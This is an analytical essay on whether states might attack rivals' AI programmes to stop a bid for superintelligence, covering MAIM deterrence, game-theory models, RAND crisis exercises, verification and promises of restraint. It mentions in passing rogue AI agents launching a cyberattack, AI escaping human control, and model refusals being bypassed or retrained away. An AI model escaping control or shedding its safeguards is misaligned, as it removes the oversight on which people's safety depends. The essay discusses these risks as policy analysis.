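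Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of a punishment far greater than anything an attacker could gain. MAIM relies mostly on the threat of disabling a project, which may not be enough to deter anyone. Suppose a bid for dominance costs 1 unit and success is worth 20. Even if rivals sabotage nine bids out of ten, the average return is 2, twice the cost. Hendrycks and his co-authors can answer that threats against other targets would add a real punishment. But a threat to bomb a nuclear power's cities or bases over an AI project is much less credible than a threat to hack a data centre.

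### Could sabotage work as a deterrent?

A state must detect a rival's bid for dominance before it can stop it. Satellites can find large data centres, but the decisive advance might be a better training method with no outward trace. Even with access to Anthropic's data and staff, METR could only roughly estimate how much progress had sped up, and a foreign intelligence service would usually know far less. In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that a state could see its rival's progress clearly enough, or act quickly enough, to make MAIM effective.

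Defenders of MAIM can reply that spies do not need exact measurements. A crash programme would employ many people and use huge amounts of electricity, and commercial laboratories are less secure than nuclear weapons plants. This is a good argument that spies could detect a project, but a much weaker one that they could tell when it becomes dangerous, which a saboteur has to know.

Even a well-informed government might not know when to act. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Delaney argues that there is no single threshold for artificial superintelligence (ASI) at which an American lead of one week would bring supremacy. Supremacy depends on the gap in ability, and the United States is unlikely to dominate China if Chinese AI remains nearly as good as American AI. A limit on the gap is harder to enforce than a limit on a particular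 ability, because a state can cross it when its own AI improves or when its rival's stalls.

Hendrycks and his co-authors single out AI that carries out AI research without people as especially dangerous. This would be a clearer limit than "dominance", but companies are automating their research gradually, so outsiders would struggle to tell when people had stopped making an important contribution. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute treats MAIM as an idea that needs changes before it can meet the conditions for deterrence. One obvious change would be to set the limit early, while there is still time to respond. But an early limit would also forbid more research that is useful and harmless, so states would have more reason to reject it or cheat.

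Lasting damage would also be hard to inflict, since copies of a model and its builders' knowledge would survive most attacks. Destroying a large data centre could delay a country much longer than corrupting a training run. The target might also hide its next project, as Iraq did after the attack on Osirak. But even temporary sabotage can preserve a balance. If one state is six months ahead and a cyberattack delays it by three, its lead is halved. The saboteur may have to attack repeatedly to keep the lead from growing again, which would resemble a continuous undeclared conflict more than deterrence.

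For this reason, MAIM also conflicts with the advice in the RAND report by Burdette and Demelash. As Clark quotes it, the report recommends "dispersed, hardened, and redundant data centers" to make attacks harder and less effective. MAIM depends on data centres staying vulnerable. A government that protects its data centres well reduces its rival's temptation to attack, but also weakens the threat that is supposed to restrain a race.

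The most serious objection is the risk of escalation. In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) question whether the threat to attack is credible. If it is, the result may be a balance in which a small provocation could set off an attack. A state that expects sabotage has reason to finish its project faster, hide it, or sabotage its rival first. Mazarr returned to these objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, writing that MAIM involves "the relentless danger of preemptive action". Strictly speaking, such attacks would be preventive rather than preemptive.

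Covert sabotage of an AI training run is safest for the attacker if the target thinks the run failed by accident, but then the sabotage will not deter the target. If the target instead finds malicious software in its data centre, it may wonder whether its power grid and missile warning systems are also infected.

Supporters of MAIM point out that the lowest steps are far from war. The United States and China already spy on each other's computer networks without armed conflict. Hendrycks and his co-authors also propose that states explain their likely responses in advance and build data centres far from cities, so that even a physical attack would kill few people. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja later answered critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), whose title stresses the comparison with other policies. That comparison is fair, and none of the alternatives is easy. But these replies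 do not remove the basic difficulty that the attacks a state could most plausibly carry out without starting a war are the ones least likely to stop a determined rival.

Delaney also distinguishes MAIM as a description of what states will do from MAIM as a policy they should adopt. Someone could expect China to sabotage an American bid for superintelligence and still think the sabotage would be a disaster. Someone else could doubt that China would act today but want both countries to develop the ability to sabotage each other and make the threat believable. Hendrycks and his co-authors defend both versions. The descriptive version seems more convincing for espionage and minor sabotage than for attacks that would halt a major programme.

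Game-theory models in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) suggest why states might choose sabotage even if it leaves both worse off. In these models, mutual sabotage can become the dominant outcome of a race between two states, and the possibility of striking first adds to the instability.

Suppose two states are in a race worth 10 to the winner, and each has an even chance of winning. Sabotage lowers a state's own payoff by 1 and raises its chance of winning to three in four if its rival does nothing, but the chances return to even if both use it. If neither state uses sabotage, each can expect 5. If only one does, it can expect 6.5 and its rival 2.5. If both do, each can expect 4. Sabotage is therefore the better choice for each state whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither used it than if both did.

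In this example the threat of sabotage makes racing less attractive but does not stop anyone from doing it. Root later adds risks that both states share, such as misuse or loss of control, and finds that these could create conditions for cooperation. That result depends on leaders taking the shared danger seriously. Leaders who care only about who wins would ignore it.

### What players do in simulated crises

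RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of simulations for policymakers, company leaders, academics and foreign partners. In its "Day After AGI" exercises, participants play senior American officials in a crisis. Someone acting as the national security adviser leads the discussion, staff present possible responses, and the participants agree on a recommendation to the president.

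*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of the Two Moonshots scenario. Players first received intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. They later learned that a leading American company claimed to have crossed a performance threshold that amounted to AGI and wanted government support, so the United States might now have a lead to protect.

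Players spent much of their time debating whether to believe the technical claims. They also debated what harm would follow if China got AGI first, and wanted the government to be able to tell quickly whether the first state to get it would gain a lasting advantage. Those who expected such an advantage favoured a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. They also took more seriously options that might help American AI but make relations with China less stable. Players who worried more about threats to humanity were willing to give up some of the American advantage for an understanding with China.

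These results fit Burdette and Demelash's framework well, since the size and permanence of the expected shift strongly influenced what players wanted to do. They also support Clark's worry about leaders who believe in powerful AI. But some players leaned towards cooperation because they believed AI could escape human control, so those who took AI seriously did not all favour the same policy.

Players in a different exercise faced a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. According to RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on the Robot Insurgency scenario, they needed above all to establish who or what was behind the attack, because this would shape how other countries responded. The same problem would arise under MAIM, where a government whose data centres suddenly failed might have to decide within hours whether the cause was an accident, a rogue AI or a foreign attack. A wrong answer could lead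 it to retaliate against an innocent country.

In a separate role-playing exercise about the development of transformative AI, players often reached international agreements but then had trouble keeping them. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and unexpected crises sometimes changed the game's course dramatically.

Rich Girven of RAND says the exercises are valuable as "structured feedback" for a policy field that is still largely speculative. They can reveal which facts officials would ask for, which arguments would persuade them and which decisions the government is not ready to make. It is much better to learn in a game than in a crisis that nobody can verify a company's claim about AGI.

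Crisis exercises cannot give the probability of an attack. If six groups play and none chooses to attack, that is weak evidence that attacks are rare, because even if 39 per cent of all groups would attack, there is about a one in twenty chance that none of the six would. The players are also not the leaders who would decide, and they advised only the American president, so the results are little guide to what Chinese leaders would do. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* adds that players have biases from their backgrounds that are hard to measure, and that games encourage people to act more than they would in reality. Someone who has given up a day for an exercise may find it dull to recommend waiting, while real leaders often prefer to wait because they would have to live with a war.

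### Reasons for doubt and for worry

Rendall and colleagues, a group of philosophers and political scientists, wrote in October 2026 that they found it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. An army massing on a border is an obvious threat, but a building full of computers may also be designing medicines. Leaders would struggle to explain to their citizens, let alone their allies, why they had risked nuclear war over it.

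Rendall and colleagues also doubt that an attack could eliminate a rival's programme, and expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while they have no experience of it. Policymakers may not dismiss it for long, because METR's evidence that AI has sped up its own development makes an intelligence explosion easier to take seriously. President Trump has also declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Such slogans are a poor guide to what a president would do in a crisis, but a Chinese official could reasonably take them as a sign that the United States hopes for a decisive victory.

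Disbelief in AI's power is an uncomfortable basis for peace. Rendall and colleagues point out that it can also lead governments to neglect the danger of losing control of AI. A sudden demonstration of AI's abilities might then turn years of complacency into panic, leaving leaders little time to learn what the technology could and could not do.

They worry mainly because states have risked nuclear war before to avoid an unfavourable shift in power. In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was placing nuclear missiles in Cuba. Several of President Kennedy's advisers wanted to bomb the missile sites. Kennedy chose a naval blockade instead, and the Soviet Union withdrew the missiles in return for an American promise not to invade Cuba and a secret promise to remove American missiles from Turkey.

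The Cuban crisis shows that a government may accept a real danger of nuclear war, but it is weaker evidence that a government would attack. Kennedy could apply pressure with a blockade, without firing first, and could confirm from the air that the missiles had gone. A president who wanted China to stop training a model could not blockade the model or photograph its removal. China would find it just as hard to check an American promise to stop. That would make a compromise more difficult than in 1962, and might leave leaders to choose between trusting a rival and attacking it.

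Rendall and colleagues think the danger of an attack would be greatest if one state could see that its rival's leading AI systems were undergoing an intelligence explosion. Waiting would then seem much riskier, and the state might have only weeks to decide. But by then an attack might come too late, because the rival could already have copied its systems to other sites or begun to use them for defence. A state that feared this would have reason to attack earlier, on weaker evidence.

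Rendall and colleagues find that China is not obviously trying, at least in public, to beat the United States to superintelligence, and argue that American companies and officials have done most to promote the idea of a race. The United States has not consistently acted like a country in a race for survival either, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell some powerful chips to China. Such sales would be very hard to explain if both governments expected the winner to dominate the world.

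An AI race could also lead to war without either government deciding to attack the other's AI programme. Rendall and colleagues expect such a race to make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. If a confrontation began over a blockade or a change of government in Taipei, fear of what the other side's AI might soon do could make each government less willing to wait or compromise.

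## How states could reduce the incentive for preventive attack

A state considering an attack on a rival's AI programme has to judge how much power the rival would gain, how quickly, and how it would use that power, and may be very unsure about all three. Governments can try to change each of these judgements, but some measures need far more trust than others. A country can strengthen its own defences without anyone's agreement, but its promise not to abuse victory is useless unless its rivals believe it.

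### Making the shift less dangerous

A state has less reason to attack if it expects to remain safe after its rival builds superintelligence. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States prepare for a rival's superintelligence by making its own AI industry harder to disable and developing ways to counter the military capabilities that rivals gain from AI. The strategy's priority is to avoid a disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course AI takes, and it does not propose to win the AI race or slow it.

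These preparations could reduce both countries' incentive to attack. If American data centres could survive an attack, China would gain less by attacking them. If the United States could defend itself against Chinese AI weapons, it would have less reason to attack China's programme. The strategy's main attraction is that it does not require China's consent. But it would do little to reassure China about American superintelligence, and a defence good enough to stop Chinese nuclear missiles would greatly alarm China.

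Michael Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* also puts resilience first. It proposes that the United States and China formally commit not to attack each other's AI programmes, whereas under MAIM, the proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues, states would threaten to sabotage a bid for dominance. The two countries would also gather better intelligence on each other's progress and invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind. Mazarr wants resilience across the whole of society, from power grids to disaster recovery, because he thinks the greater danger may be a series of separate threats, such as terrorists using AI or systems escaping control.

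Mazarr expects superintelligence to come in many small, uneven steps, with no single moment at which one state could impose its will. If he is wrong, states would find it hardest to keep a promise not to attack when that promise mattered most. He wrote in February 2026, before METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. That estimate makes a gradual path less certain, though armies and factories would still adapt slowly. The Rideout strategy depends less on gradual progress, but a sudden breakthrough would leave little time to build the defences it needs.

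Protection may not deter every cyberattack. Writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller warns that an attack that costs almost nothing may be worth trying even if it will probably fail. Some forms of protection also make it harder to reassure a rival, but he finds several that do not. For example, spare capacity and better ways to trace cyberattacks make a country safer without giving it much more power to attack.

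### The ABM Treaty as a precedent

The United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences, a destabilising technology, in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. A state with good defences might be tempted to strike first, because it would have to stop only the few missiles that survived its attack. When President Johnson proposed limits in 1967, Premier Kosygin objected that defence was moral and attack was not. The treaty allowed each country two sites with 100 interceptor missiles at each, and banned defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. In 1974 the two governments reduced the limit to one site.

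The United States and the Soviet Union could each use satellites to check the other's compliance with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, because missile defences needed huge radars that took years to build. In 1983 the United States found one near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow it. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar. The two sides could argue about it for six years because one unfinished radar did not threaten to change the military balance quickly.

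A similar treaty could limit the uses of AI that most threaten nuclear deterrence, such as ocean-wide networks for tracking submarines, without restricting other uses. These networks need many sensors, which a rival has some chance of finding. The treaty would reduce the most dangerous part of the power shift, but it would do little against cyberattacks on the systems that carry launch orders, because satellites cannot detect the code used in such attacks.

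Missile defences were easier to give up than AI would be, because they were expensive and worked poorly. The United States closed its only site in 1976 after a few months of operation. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not stop either superpower from adding thousands of nuclear warheads. Either country could leave with six months' notice, as the United States did in 2002, and a state on the verge of superintelligence might accomplish a great deal in that time.

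### When mutual slowing is stable

Slower AI development would give a declining state more time to catch up, adapt its forces or negotiate. In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model when two countries would both hold back. Each country either develops AGI at a baseline pace or races, moving faster with less attention to risk. The country that builds AGI first gets A, and the other gets B. If only one races, the slower country has a chance x, below one half, of finishing first. If either races, both lose c, which represents dangers such as misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers.

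A country that races alone gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) before subtracting that cost. If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.2, the gain is 2.4. The table gives one country's expected payoff for two values of the shared cost.

| What the countries do | Payoff if the shared cost is 1 | Payoff if the shared cost is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 6 | 6 |
| This country races alone | 7.4 | 5.4 |
| This country holds back alone | 2.6 | 0.6 |
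| Both race | 5 | 3 |

When the cost is 1, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer mutual restraint. When the cost is 3, a country does worse by racing if its rival holds back, so the countries face a trust dilemma like the one Katzke and Futerman describe. A country should then hold back only if it thinks its rival is more than 80 per cent likely to do the same. That threshold is the gain from racing (2.4) divided by the shared cost (3).

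A country could lower that threshold by promising to share the benefits of AGI. If the loser could expect a payoff of 6 instead of 2, the gain from racing alone would fall to 1.2, and 40 per cent confidence would be enough. But the winner would have to keep this promise after winning, so the commitment problem would return.

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in each round until one builds AGI. If one country races, the other can punish it by racing in every later round. With a shared cost of 1, countries that choose only once end up in a race. But suppose they choose repeatedly, and each round without AGI is worth 1 to each country if both hold back, 0.8 if both race, and 1.5 to a country that races alone. By the report's formula, restraint lasts if AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, but not if it has a 50 per cent chance, because a country that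 cheated would be too likely to win before the punishment did much harm. An agreement would therefore be easiest to maintain while AGI seemed far away, when leaders would also see the least need for one.

Root is less hopeful about repeated choices, which make the competition worse in Root's models. Abraham and colleagues also assume that the two countries agree on the size of the shared danger, which may not be true of the United States and China. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that President Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while President Xi has said that it must develop under human control.

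### What inspectors would have to see

Countries cannot punish a rival for cheating, or be 80 per cent sure that it is holding back, unless they can observe what it is doing. According to Patell and Guest's *Demonstrating Restraint*, a country would have to confirm both that the AI systems it knows about are unable or unwilling to do what the agreement forbids and that no other highly capable systems exist.

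To check a known model, inspectors would have to test it and then make sure that the country was still using the same version, because anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can cheaply retrain it to stop refusing requests. To rule out secret models, inspectors would have to account for most of the country's advanced chips. To verify an agreement to slow AI development, they would also need to know whether a data centre was training a new model or serving customers, and whether researchers had found a way to get more from the same chips.

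Such inspections could expose industrial and military secrets, so Vaynman and Volpe, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies instead of a universal treaty. Its members would adopt standards that make military AI easier to recognise, such as running it on separate hardware. Companies might join to win government business or keep access to markets. These standards could make AI weapons easier to count, but they would help much less with a general model that can design both medicines and missiles.

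Inspectors would also make mistakes. Suppose a country cheats in 5 per cent of the periods between inspections. Its rival's inspectors detect 90 per cent of the cheating, but raise a false alarm in 10 per cent of honest periods. About two-thirds of their alarms would then be false. These inspections would make a government more dangerous if it treated every alarm as a reason to attack, so an agreement would also need a way to investigate and settle disputes.

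### Promises about what the winner would do

China would have little reason to fear a much stronger United States if it were sure the Americans would never use their strength to threaten its survival. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could make such a promise credible. One way is to send a costly signal, which means accepting or risking some loss to make the promise more believable. They consider four kinds of costly signal.

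| Signal | When the state pays | Example | Could it restrain a dominant state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, only if it breaks its promise | A public pledge that would damage its reputation if broken | Yes, if the penalty is large enough |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Money spent on making AI follow rules | No |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | A commitment to fund that work every year | No |
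| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers some of the cost if it keeps its promise | Assets held by a third party | Yes, if the assets are valuable enough |

Sunk and instalment costs fail to signal restraint because an aggressive state has even more reason than a restrained one to avoid a preventive war. Suppose war would leave either kind of state worse off by 20, and domination would be worth 100 to the aggressive one. A restrained state would accept a loss of up to 20 to prevent the war, while an aggressive state would accept up to 120 because it would also gain the chance to dominate. An aggressive state would therefore accept any loss that a restrained state would, so the rival learns nothing from seeing a state accept it.

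If the penalty for breaking the promise is more than 100, even an aggressive state is better off keeping its word, so the rival does not need to know which kind of state it faces. But a penalty that large may not exist. Patell and Guest call this the power-shift problem. A sum that seems enormous today could be trivial to a country that AI has made much richer, and foreign governments may be unable to punish a state that no longer needs them. American voters also might not want to punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary.

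Patell and Guest's type-shift problem is that a government that sincerely promises not to dominate its rival can change. A president who means to keep the promise may lose office, or may become more ambitious once domination is possible. Suppose the rival would lose 20 from a preventive war and 100 from being dominated. It should attack if it sees more than a 20 per cent chance of such a change, even if it fully trusts the present government. The example assumes that domination would be worse than war. If an attack on the United States would probably bring nuclear retaliation, war could easily be worse, in which case the rival would not attack even without a promise.

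Patell and Guest also consider foreclosure guarantees, which would make it impossible for the United States to threaten a rival's survival. American companies might build AI that cannot design decisive weapons, or that always refuses to. But dangerous abilities tend to emerge as AI improves in general, and developers cannot yet make refusals reliable. Even an AI that helped only with ordinary science might make discoveries that the army could turn into weapons, or help build a successor without the same limits.

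### Could a rival believe a model's specification?

AI companies train their models to follow written specifications of how the models should behave. Patell and Guest suggest that these specifications include respect for other countries' sovereignty, which the United States has already promised in the UN Charter. If the training worked, an American model would refuse to help plan the overthrow of the Chinese government.

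Chinese officials could read the specification but could not easily tell how well the training had worked. Users often get models to do things their developers have forbidden. American forces might also have their own version of the model, or retrain it once a crisis began. To make this harder, Patell and Guest suggest that the government audit any version without the guarantee, let few people use it, and change the specification only through a public process. These rules would make a secret reversal more difficult, but they probably would not stop a president determined to dominate China.

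The word "sovereignty" would also be disputed, because China considers Taiwan part of its territory. If American models treated Taiwan as Chinese territory, they might refuse to help defend it, which the United States would be very unlikely to allow. If they didn't, China might consider the clause worthless on the issue it cares about most. A narrower rule against helping to destroy another country's government or nuclear deterrent would avoid some of this dispute.

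China would therefore be unwise to rely on such a clause, but it could still treat the clause as weak evidence of American intentions, which can matter when a government is unsure. Suppose China would attack only if it put the risk of domination above 20 per cent. It thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that AI can make domination possible, an 80 per cent chance that the United States would then get such AI first, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would abuse it. Multiplying these gives a risk of about 38 per cent. If several measures together halved the chance of abuse to 30 per cent, the risk would fall to about 19 per cent, just below the level at which China would attack.

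Patell and Guest place most of their hope in this kind of uncertainty. They think reassuring China would be very difficult if it were certain that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and wanted to exploit it. They also point out that a promise may not have to last forever, since China might expect to catch up.

Stronger measures would demand much more of the United States. Congress could require the president to consult it before a first strike, though the Trump administration said it did not need congressional approval to bomb Iran in 2025. The United States could also keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, the host country could destroy the chips. Patell and Guest also consider weapons that would fire only after an enemy attack, but an enemy might trick such weapons into staying locked while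 it attacked. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such limits today.

### Policy in December 2026

The United States and China have so far agreed mainly to talk. After Trump and Xi met in Washington in September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The name is misleading, because Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. The Chinese government's announcement calls it an AI dialogue (quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The two governments also agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, but the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

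An incident channel could reduce uncertainty in a crisis. If data centres in China suddenly failed, Chinese officials could ask the Americans whether they were responsible, and the Americans could share any evidence that a rogue AI had caused the failure. China might not believe the answer, but it would not have to rely on suspicion alone. The channel would not change how much power either country expected the other to gain, and the dialogue could do so only if it led to limits on AI or to inspections.

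Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Such a rule could make an accidental war less likely, but it would not remove the motive for a preventive one, because a human commander could still use superior AI to dominate a rival.

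On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits would mainly slow the power shift, but they could also make it smaller, because a leader that stopped at a limit would give others time to catch up. For the same reason, American companies would be reluctant to stop unless Chinese companies did too.

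OpenAI suggested measuring AI progress by perplexity, which is calculated from a model's loss and, like loss, leaves out the gains from reinforcement learning. On 4 December Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's figures and offered to collaborate, but he argued that perplexity is easy to game and that limiting it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. If governments limited perplexity by treaty, a country could comply while its AI kept getting more powerful, and its rival would still have reason to fear falling behind.
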